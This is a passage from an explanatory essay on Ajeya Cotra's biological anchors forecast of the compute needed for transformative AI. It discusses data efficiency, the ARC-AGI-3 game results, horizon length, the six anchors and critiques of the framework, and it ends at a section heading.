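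Networks seem to need roughly as much text as a child gets to learn grammar, but those trained only on text need far more to learn common sense. To test whether pictures would help, the organisers included a track in which half the words came with images, but no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' baseline models. That counts against the idea that adding sight would quickly close the gap, although captioned still pictures are a poor substitute for handling things and asking questions, as a child does.

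The organisers also found that entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, even though every entry in a track had the same limit on the number of words in its training text. For 2025 they limited entries to ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear everything said to them repeated hundreds of times.

### Buying back data with compute

Developers of large models care about that trade because they are running short of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3 percent each year, while the compute used to train language models on text grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute.

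Making more passes over the text and enlarging the network both helped at first, then made the model worse, because it began to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that also hold in new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages the network from storing details. The best weight decay for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual strength. With weight decay tuned this way, larger networks always did better, up to the largest they tried. They then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Networks that start from different random weights tend to learn different features of the text, so the average can use features that any one of them missed.

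The researchers measured how the ordinary method improves with more text, then estimated how much text it would need to match each result. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the best single network and 3.75 times as much to match an average of five networks. By extending the trends to infinitely many networks of infinite size, they estimated a limit of 5.17 times. So even with unlimited compute, using these methods on 200 million tokens would only match using the ordinary method on about a billion.

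Running many networks for every answer would take a lot of compute, but it proved mostly unnecessary. Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate text together, then trained one new network, the same size as each of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new network kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that the gains shrank quickly after that. To calculate how much each repeated token adds, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained a network several times over the same text and found how much fresh text would have given the same result in one pass. They then divided the amount beyond the original text by the number of repeated tokens.

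For example, suppose five passes over 100 million tokens work as well as one pass over 300 million fresh ones. The 400 million repeated tokens replaced 200 million fresh ones, so each was worth half a fresh token on average. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes for a typical training budget, and after about ten when the network was small for the amount of training.

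The penalty for training on repeated text instead of fresh text grew almost in proportion to the number of extra passes and to the size of the network, and shrank as the amount of unique text grew. This is why a larger network doesn't always help. With a billion tokens of unique text, Chai and Xiong predicted the best result from a network of 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 passes. Beyond that point, spending more compute on a larger network or more passes made the model worse.

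That limit depends on the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that networks could benefit from more passes if their weights were updated after smaller batches of text and the documents were joined differently on each pass. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went much further with a network of 1.8 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the weight adjustments, saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, and trained each copy both to imitate the previous one and to predict the text. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more influence to the more useful ones.

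With 960 passes in total, this did as well as a standard method would with about 12.9 times the data. But a simpler average of eight networks had already matched the standard method with about 10 times the data after 256 passes, and q0 had matched it with about 12 times the data after the same number. Increasing the passes from 256 to 960 raised that last multiple by less than a tenth.

We can estimate how much compute it took to make up for having less data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so 960 passes over 100 million tokens with this network take about 10²¹ FLOP. One pass over 1.29 billion new tokens would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Mandal and colleagues used over 70 times as much compute to replace 13 times as much data, and the last part of the improvement took by far the most compute.

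If a gain of 12.9 held for the largest models, it would reduce the data factor from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between about 800 and 8,000. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at every amount of text they tried, but they stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, a six-thousandth of what the largest models use. These methods use data considerably more efficiently, but they don't make a network learn like a child. The q0 model remained weak in absolute terms. After reading about as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, it correctly answered 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

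Compute can also produce new experience without more human text. A program that plays chess against itself can keep generating new games, and a model can attempt millions of mathematics problems if a proof checker marks the answers. This works best where a computer can easily tell a good result from a bad one, so it helps much less with learning to run a school or comfort a patient.

### Whether brains are undertrained

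The experiments with limited text used networks that were very large for the amount they read. The brain may be an extreme case of this imbalance. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if the best balance between size and data is the same for brains as for AI systems, the best amount of data for a human brain would be about 10,000 times what a person encounters in a lifetime.

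The usual rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, that comes to 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Someone who has heard or read 10⁹ words has received about a six-millionth of that. We get MacAskill and Moorhouse's smaller estimate of the shortfall only if we also count sights and sounds, at several hundred tokens per second of life.

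By either count, a person has far more synapses than examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues' largest network had seven parameters for every token of text, while a brain has at least 300,000 synapses for every word. A large network with the right training can learn more from each token than a small one, so part of people's advantage may come from having many more connections rather than a better way of learning. The brain also uses much more computation on each word. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does hundreds of trillions of FLOP for every word it reads, while a simple trillion-parameter model does about six trillion for every token in training.

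This is also why the gap looks smaller when we measure it in compute. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimated for a human brain up to adulthood (the lifetime anchor), while the ratio in words is at least 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimated the compute gap at 100,000 times, but they assumed a future model that would use 10²⁹ FLOP and be about as capable as a person.

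No person can have 10,000 lifetimes of experience, so humans evolved to learn with a large brain and relatively little training. A developer who found an equally good learning method could choose a better balance between model size and amount of training, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the best possible algorithms are probably far more efficient than the brain.

The weak point of this argument is that it applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to brains. The rule describes transformers that read text once, and nobody has shown that brains follow anything like it. Many synapses may do jobs that involve little learning, such as keeping the heart beating. Chai and Xiong also found that ordinary networks get worse when they are this large for their data. If people can learn from so little because their brains are so large, the brain must have some very effective way to avoid memorising,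 and that would itself be part of a better learning method.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The comparisons so far concern a whole education. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how quickly people and models learn something small that is new to them. It consists of puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get the grid and a list of permitted actions, but no rules, goal or running score, so they can only learn what the actions do by trying them (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

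Each action provides some experience, so the number of actions can serve as a measure of data. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human standard comes from about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Each person tried about nine games in 90 minutes. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model scores 100 percent if it finishes every level without exceeding that number.

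The best officially tested model scored 0.51 percent at the launch and 7.78 percent in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent when its software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer on average, so its data factor on these games was about a half.

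Once a frontier model figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's organisers had instead expected that models might eventually solve the games but would need much more exploration than people.

The standard isn't especially demanding. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that models were originally compared with the second-best player on each level, but that the standard was changed to the median so that one lucky run couldn't determine it. The best people may still beat Astra on many levels. People also had little time to think in their 90-minute sessions, while a model can write thousands of tokens between moves, so its efficiency with actions is partly another case of compute replacing data. But even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with full memory.

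Memory made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official set-up. Its earlier low score was mostly due to losing the reasoning behind its previous moves.

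By December the gap between the two set-ups had narrowed. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent with only its own notes, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with notes and 100 percent with full memory. ARC Prize doesn't regard any of this as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and people spent only about ten minutes on each. The results do show that a model can have a high data factor in training and a low one afterwards.

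### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this was both obvious and fundamental. He was puzzled that models could do well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes in practice, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another.

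Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student's talent carries over to other work. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, since developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then create more.

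He also considered whether evolution explains the difference. It might explain it for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours partly because their visual system is already excellent. But our ancestors weren't selected for algebra or programming, yet people learn both from few examples and with little outside correction. Sutskever concluded that people have a better general way of learning.

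One reply is that the newer skills may be built from older ones. Programming draws on planning, language and keeping track of objects, and evolution had time to work on all of these. Another reply is that the second student's 100 hours came after some twenty years of other learning, so we should compare those hours with what a trained model needs to learn its next task. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than a typical person. That result came after Sutskever spoke, and it removes one of the more natural examples of his claim.

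It doesn't refute the claim itself. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games, and then we couldn't judge from its success how well it applies what it knows to a very different field. The word count also still supports Sutskever on learning from scratch. No published method trains a network to an adult's general competence on a billion words, even after generous allowances for data quality and for the model's much wider knowledge.

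How much this gap matters depends on whether anyone can record or generate enough experience. If the data factor is 10,000, a skill that takes a person 100 hours to learn would take a network a million hours. A company could get that much experience by recording 1,000 workers for 1,000 hours each, and for mathematics or programming it could generate the practice automatically. But nobody could collect a million hours of treating a disease with fifty known patients, or of founding a new branch of science. If Sutskever is right, models should stay weakest where experience is rare and nobody can generate it.

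### Learning after deployment

In a 2025 essay, Patel made a related argument about models in use. He wrote that employees are valuable mainly because they learn from their mistakes and pick up how their workplace operates, whereas a model starts every session where it started the last one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of complete beginners who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, but nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

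The brain keeps learning while it is in use. Olin-Ammentorp lists ways in which people learn over seconds, as new memories form, over hours, as sleep consolidates them, and over months, as skills improve with practice. Developers usually have to run a separate training process to change a network's weights. Retraining from scratch is impractical for everyday lessons, since training even a model of 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. Adjusting the finished weights takes much less energy, but training on new material tends to overwrite what the network learned before, unless developers mix in enough of the old material.

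Written notes may also give a system some ability to learn from experience. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an openly available model compressed to run on one graphics card. The system did not train its weights on the test games. It tested guesses about each game's rules with short sequences of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files it could consult later. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 percent on the public games by having unmodified models write each game's rules as a program and correct the program whenever its predictions were wrong, though some games got a second attempt with a stronger model.

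This answers part of Patel's objection, since a model with files doesn't start from nothing each time. But a person finishes one of the games in about ten minutes, while jobs last for years. Some models can process a million tokens, about 750,000 words, at once. Someone reading four words a second for eight hours a day would read that much in a week. Beyond that limit, the model has to select what to save in its files, and some of what an experienced worker knows is hard to put into words, as with playing the saxophone.

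Updating the weights efficiently would help with such skills. Kim and colleagues took a finished model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further in mathematics on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. By repeating the text and averaging eight copies of the model, they got a slightly better average score than a single model trained on the entire collection. But 4 billion tokens is still more than most people read in a lifetime, and a new employee learns the job from much less.

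Developers can also pool the experience of many copies of a model, which employers cannot do with people. If 100,000 copies each do ten hours of similar work, the next version can learn from a million hours of experience. In bookkeeping or customer support, a network with a data factor of 10,000 could therefore gather within a day the experience it needs to learn what a person learns in 100 hours, provided that customers let the developer use the records and someone can tell which work was good. Pooling helps little with knowledge that exists in only one place, such as how a particular factory's oldest machine behaves in cold weather, because a model would have to learn it from the same few winters as everyone else.

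## Turning the gap into a training requirement

We can't find the training requirement by simply multiplying the size factor by the data factor, because a larger network usually needs more experience to make good use of its extra parameters. Cotra allowed for this with a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

Training takes K × Pᵅ data points, where a data point is enough experience to show whether a small change to the network helped. Each data point lasts H subjective seconds, so the total experience is H × K × Pᵅ subjective seconds. The network uses F units of compute per subjective second, so the total compute is F × H × K × Pᵅ.

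| Term | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Running compute per subjective second | 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| H | Effective horizon length | Anywhere from 1 to 10⁹ subjective seconds |
| P | Number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| α | Data exponent: how fast the number of data points grows with the network | 0.8 |
| K | Data constant: scales the number of data points up or down for a network of any size | About 260 |

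Raising 3 × 10¹⁴ to the power of 0.8 gives about 4 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by 260 gives 10¹⁴ data points, or one for every three parameters. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training takes 10³⁰ × H FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds. That is 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4's training run if the horizon is one second, and nearly 200 million times if it is one day.

K is the roughest of these estimates. Cotra worked with ranges, and the medians of her results imply between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ data points, so 10¹⁴ is a round number in the middle. In an example about a much smaller network, she used a K of 1,700, which would give 6 × 10¹⁴ data points here.

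We can check the total against the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would train on 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At four tokens per subjective second, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of data, which would take 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP to train on. The formula gives the same answer for a horizon of 15 seconds.

### What happens when the network has to be larger

Suppose the network has to be ten times larger than this. Each subjective second then takes ten times as much compute, and the number of data points rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Training therefore takes about 63 times as much compute.

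If the network instead needs ten times as many data points at the same size, or if each data point lasts ten times as long, training takes only ten times as much compute. Compute grows in proportion to the data factor and the horizon, but nearly with the square of the network's size.

Errors in the size factor therefore matter more. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the training requirement is wrong by a factor of about 4,000. When we combined the brain's compute with the size factor, we got an uncertainty in running compute of 2.8 orders of magnitude in either direction. In training compute, this becomes about five orders of magnitude.

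By the same arithmetic, the requirement falls to 1.6 × 10²⁸ × H if the size factor in 2026 is about one instead of Cotra's ten.

These results depend on the exponent α. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), by Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman, tested whether networks that learn from rewards follow the same pattern as language models. The researchers trained networks of many sizes on video games and on recognising handwritten digits, and found that the best network size grew as compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. Since compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, those powers imply an α between 0.25 and 1.5.

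That is a wide range, and Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally. They thought careful enough measurement might show that the power is 0.5 in every domain, which would make α equal to 1. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also implies an α of 1.

Whether α is 0.8 or 1 makes a fairly small difference. Going from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 3 × 10¹⁴ makes the network about 1,700 times larger. The data it needs rises about 380-fold if α is 0.8 and 1,700-fold if α is 1, so the choice changes the final requirement by a factor of 4.5. But if α were 1.5, the data would rise 70,000-fold.

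The formula also implies far more experience than networks now get. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training lasts 3 × 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, about eight million times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. By the same measure, the data factor for today's largest models is about 6,000. At a size factor of one, a network the size of a brain would need only about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it could learn enough from the 10¹³ tokens those models train on.

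Cotra's figure is higher because the formula increases the amount of training data with the size of the network. This is a sensible way to use a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that the network needs all that data to reach a given level of ability. In the experiments with limited text, larger networks learned more from the same text when they were trained the right way. The formula could therefore overstate the requirement considerably, though nobody has trained a network of this size to find out.

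### How long a data point lasts

The effective horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Cotra defines it as how much data a model must process before it is clear "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon*).

A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a shop's choice of winter stock can't be scored for months. Chance also lengthens the horizon. If a change raises a player's probability of winning from 50 to 51 percent, it takes about 10,000 games to be reasonably sure it helped.

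Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it can learn something from the outcome. It differs from the "time horizon" that the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports for finished models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

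Cotra expected long horizons partly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She thought researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm that good by hand, so they would have to use ordinary training to find a network with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals. An animal that learns slightly faster than its rivals may need much of its life to benefit, so the feedback for natural selection took months or years. Training might need feedback on the same timescale.

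Cotra estimated the cost of a small version of this, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. With a K of 1,700, training it would take about 6 × 10¹⁰ data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

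But the length of a task doesn't determine the length of the horizon. A model can imitate people who already know which actions bring benefits years later, or a supervisor can reward those actions immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision may also consist of short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. A model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits may learn a rule that works for numbers of any length.

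Even when some lessons take a long time, there may be few of them. Suppose a robot needs a million one-second data points to learn to walk, and 100 data points of 10,000 seconds each to learn which direction is worth walking in. Each set takes a million seconds, so the average data point lasts about two seconds. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2 may be a real example. Games last around 20 minutes, but the program became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, mainly because it was very good at fast combat.

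The average depends heavily on the mix of short and long data points. Suppose that 80 percent of the data points last one second, 80 percent of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average is then 15 minutes. If the share at each stage is 20 percent instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knows which average is closer to the truth for a transformative model.

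Hilton and colleagues tested part of the theory on a deliberately simple task, in which a network had to recognise handwritten digits. They varied the horizon, meaning how many later steps of reward the network took into account when judging each answer. The data needed to reach 99 percent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If a task's fixed amount is large, a moderately longer horizon increases the total only slightly. Once the horizon is long enough, the data needed grows in proportion to it, as Cotra assumed.

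The steps in this experiment were independent, so the network never had to explore or carry out a plan. The researchers didn't know whether realistic tasks have horizons long enough for the fixed part to become negligible. They found that training needs vary widely between tasks. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digits to use compute efficiently.

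*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes two ways to estimate the multiplier for a new task. Researchers can measure how performance improves with data on the task itself, or reason about how long its feedback takes. According to the essay, the number of data points more likely than not grows in proportion to parameters, but the multiplier is still hard to estimate. Measurements on the task itself would be better, but nobody can make them for a transformative task until models are close to doing it.

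The abilities of recent models provide some indirect evidence about the training horizon. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest range of horizons, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of each data point in its training. Suppose a simple trillion-parameter model can do tasks that take a person five hours. At four tokens per subjective second, it uses about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, and the formula gives it about 10¹² data points. If each data point lasted five hours, training would take about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Grok 4's training took.

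Grok 4's compute would be enough to train that model with a horizon of about one minute. If we also assume the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Patel and Han measured in small models, the horizon rises to about 45 minutes. Either way, a model apparently learns to do long tasks mostly from experience with much quicker feedback. This favours Cotra's shorter horizons, at least for the kinds of work that METR tests. The same may not be true of skills such as running an organisation, where useful feedback is slow and there are few good examples to imitate.

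### The six anchors

Cotra used six biological anchors, which covered several horizons and methods. Each anchor's weight was her probability that it would best describe the least compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does by the age of 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
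| Short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
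| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | No estimate | 10% |

The three horizon anchors use the same network and differ only in H, which has middle values of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. Our simplified total of 10³⁰ × H gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, within about a factor of three of Cotra's medians. Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected imitation, feedback and short reasoning steps to reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but not by five or six.

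For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the running compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but reduced the parameters to 750 million, one for each byte in the human genome. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact. She took more seriously the idea that an ordinary large network might learn most of what it needs from quick feedback, and that the size of the genome might indicate how many lessons with slow feedback it also needs.

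Even so, she thought the lack of progress in meta-learning by 2020 counted against it. If the number of slow lessons depended only on the size of the genome, training a model to learn new games would have cost a few million dollars instead of $200 million. Several companies could have afforded the lower cost, but none had succeeded.

### From one lifetime to 10²⁸ FLOP

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. AlphaStar's training took about a tenth of that, so this figure would have implied that transformative AI was almost achievable in 2020. Cotra raised it by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, for several reasons.

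Networks have already needed much more experience than one lifetime provides. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained for about 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for about 10,000, and neither was close to transformative. Larger networks also need more training data, as well as more compute to process each piece of it. If a network needs ten times the running compute of a brain, we should therefore expect it to need almost 100 times the training compute, before allowing for any weakness in how it learns.

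Another reason comes from Christiano's comparison of machines with living things. Cotra thought running a brain was like an organ's use of energy, while the computation it does over a whole childhood was more like the energy needed to build one. Human technology tends to trail nature by one to three orders of magnitude in using energy, but by three to five in manufacturing. Babies may also inherit some knowledge of faces, objects and language, which a network would have to learn or researchers would have to build in.

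Cotra called the choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary. The reasons also overlap, since inherited knowledge is one possible explanation for why networks need more experience.

The rest of the increase, from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, comes from an argument about markets. AlphaStar's training used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If transformative AI needed only that much compute, or somewhat more, some company would probably have trained it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ and gave less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's range and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

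Cotra thought the most likely way for the lifetime anchor to hold was for a network using only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second to be enough, with horizons of one to ten seconds. She considered this quite unlikely because such a network would be much more efficient than a brain. But a trillion-parameter model reading at human speed uses only about ten times the higher figure, and models of roughly that size now do research mathematics. This makes the anchor more plausible than its 5 percent weight implied.

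### Adding up evolution

To estimate how much computation evolution did, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation all animals did in an average second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

Tiny animals contribute a surprisingly large part of the computation. At any moment there are about 10²¹ nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. If each nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP/s, together they do 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The seven billion people in Cotra's calculation do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of evolutionary history. Cotra therefore used the nematodes as the average for the whole period:

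10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This counts nervous systems but not the world in which they evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of how much compute simulating that world would add. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated that simulating an environment would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. At the other extreme, simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to 10⁶⁰. The true figure depends on how detailed the environment must be for selection to produce intelligence, the question Lin raised about re-running evolution.

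Ahuja and Schmidt also list an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that allows for the chance that evolution usually fails to produce intelligence. This could raise the compute required by as much as six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

There are also two reasons to expect a much lower total. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far more animals than an efficient search would need. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can still die of an infection. Cotra recognised these possible reductions but left the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted.

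### The probability left for a difference in kind

The last 10 percent covers cases that would need more compute than the evolution anchor allows. Some of these involve a difference in kind, such as training that would always get stuck at poor weights however much compute it had. In the rest, the requirement is finite but larger than the anchor. Cotra didn't try to separate the two, and when she calculated dates she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in either case.

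She called that assumption somewhat conservative. The 10 percent applies to the methods of 2020, and researchers could discover a method that does a currently impossible task with little compute. For example, a circuit for the lamp with 100 switches needs 6 × 10²⁹ parts if it has two layers, but only 396 if it processes the switches one after another.

The dividing line at 10⁴¹ FLOP also doesn't mark the limit of attainable compute. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the short-horizon median would have cost about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and the evolution anchor would have cost ten billion years of world output. Cotra could treat these as differences in degree only because she expected chips and algorithms to improve. If those improvements stopped early, the higher anchors would in practice describe a difference in kind, and the probability of such a difference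 would be well above 10 percent.

Cotra thought someone could reasonably put the probability of "none of these" at 25 percent, but saw no good case for 50 percent or more. One of her reasons was that networks had already learned some abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of the computation. She estimated that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If networks needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

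This is good evidence that evolution is a wasteful way to produce some abilities. But people notice the tasks AI has succeeded at, and those may be the tasks where networks save the most compute. In 2020 the important exception was learning new skills quickly, which Cotra thought a transformative model would need. GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar games makes that exception much weaker.

Cotra also argued that researchers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. That would reduce the compute needed for a search that works. But it gives us less reason to think the search would work at all, because researchers might leave out something that evolution needed, and greater efficiency wouldn't make up for that.

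Cotra also doubted that even experts could be confident that a training run as large as the evolution anchor allows would fail, since most of them had never considered one. The anchor allows almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That would be enough to make a network more than eight orders of magnitude larger and still train it on more data than it should need based on current trends.

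That is a fair objection to confident predictions that such a run would fail, but if nobody can judge what it would do, nobody can be confident that it would succeed either. Twenty orders of magnitude more compute also doesn't help much if the compute needed grows exponentially. In the lamp example, a two-layer circuit larger by that factor could handle only about 166 switches instead of 100. Cotra's argument works well if a network needs a fixed multiple of the brain's compute, but poorly if the multiple rises steeply with the difficulty of the task.

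In 2020, these arguments together made 25 percent at least as reasonable as 10 percent. The mathematical results and the games since then are evidence against a barrier that extra compute can't overcome, so 10 percent or less is easier to defend now. Justifying 50 percent would require a specific reason to expect failure, and none of the arguments we examined for a difference in kind was strong enough to provide one.

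The choice affects the overall requirement less than we might expect. If we add up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, we reach 35 percent after the genome anchor and 65 percent after the medium-horizon anchor. The median is therefore near the middle of the medium-horizon range, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If "none of these" gets 25 percent and the other weights shrink in proportion, the median stays in the medium-horizon range but moves closer to the top. If "none of these" gets 50 percent, the median moves beyond the evolution anchor, and the forecast gives even odds that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

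### How far to trust the result

Cotra acknowledged that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. No experiment has shown whether the long-horizon anchor should get a weight of 15 percent or 5 percent. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing her report, she wrote that the estimates were still changing and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

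Some of those choices barely affect the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that deleting every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes it, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. But that only shows the average is close to the middle anchor. Moving the medium horizon's 30 percent to the short horizon lowers the halfway point by about two orders of magnitude, into the upper part of the short-horizon range. The evidence that models learn long tasks from quick feedback supports a shift in that direction.

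In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar recalculated Cotra's forecast using predictions about chip prices, spending and algorithms from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so Hadshar used Cotra's. Hadshar noted that the result is very sensitive to this requirement, and that the participants would probably not have accepted Cotra's assumptions. If the requirement is low enough, their pessimism about chips and spending hardly affects the forecast date.

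Yudkowsky's objection goes further. He doubted that we can learn anything from the brain's compute about how much AI needs. If he is right, reweighting the anchors won't help, because five of the six depend on an estimate of the brain's compute and the sixth also counts computation in other animals' nervous systems. The formula also bases the number of parameters on the brain, so it can't account for a small network becoming good enough. If researchers built a transformative model with a trillion parameters, the formula would still put the requirement at 300 trillion.

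Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute that a transformative model would need, so it starts from measurements of real networks instead of a disputed estimate of the brain. It still has to assume how small a model's prediction error must become before the model can do transformative work, and nobody has measured that.

We can also keep Cotra's formula but assume that a network a hundredth the size of her central estimate is enough. It would have 3 trillion parameters and use 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second. Because the training requirement scales with nearly the square of network size, it falls by a factor of about 4,000, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ × H. At the short-horizon anchor's middle value of 32 seconds, that is 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 16 times Grok 4's training run. With a horizon of a year, the same network would still need about 8 × 10³³ FLOP.

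## Testing whether the gap stays fixed or grows with scale

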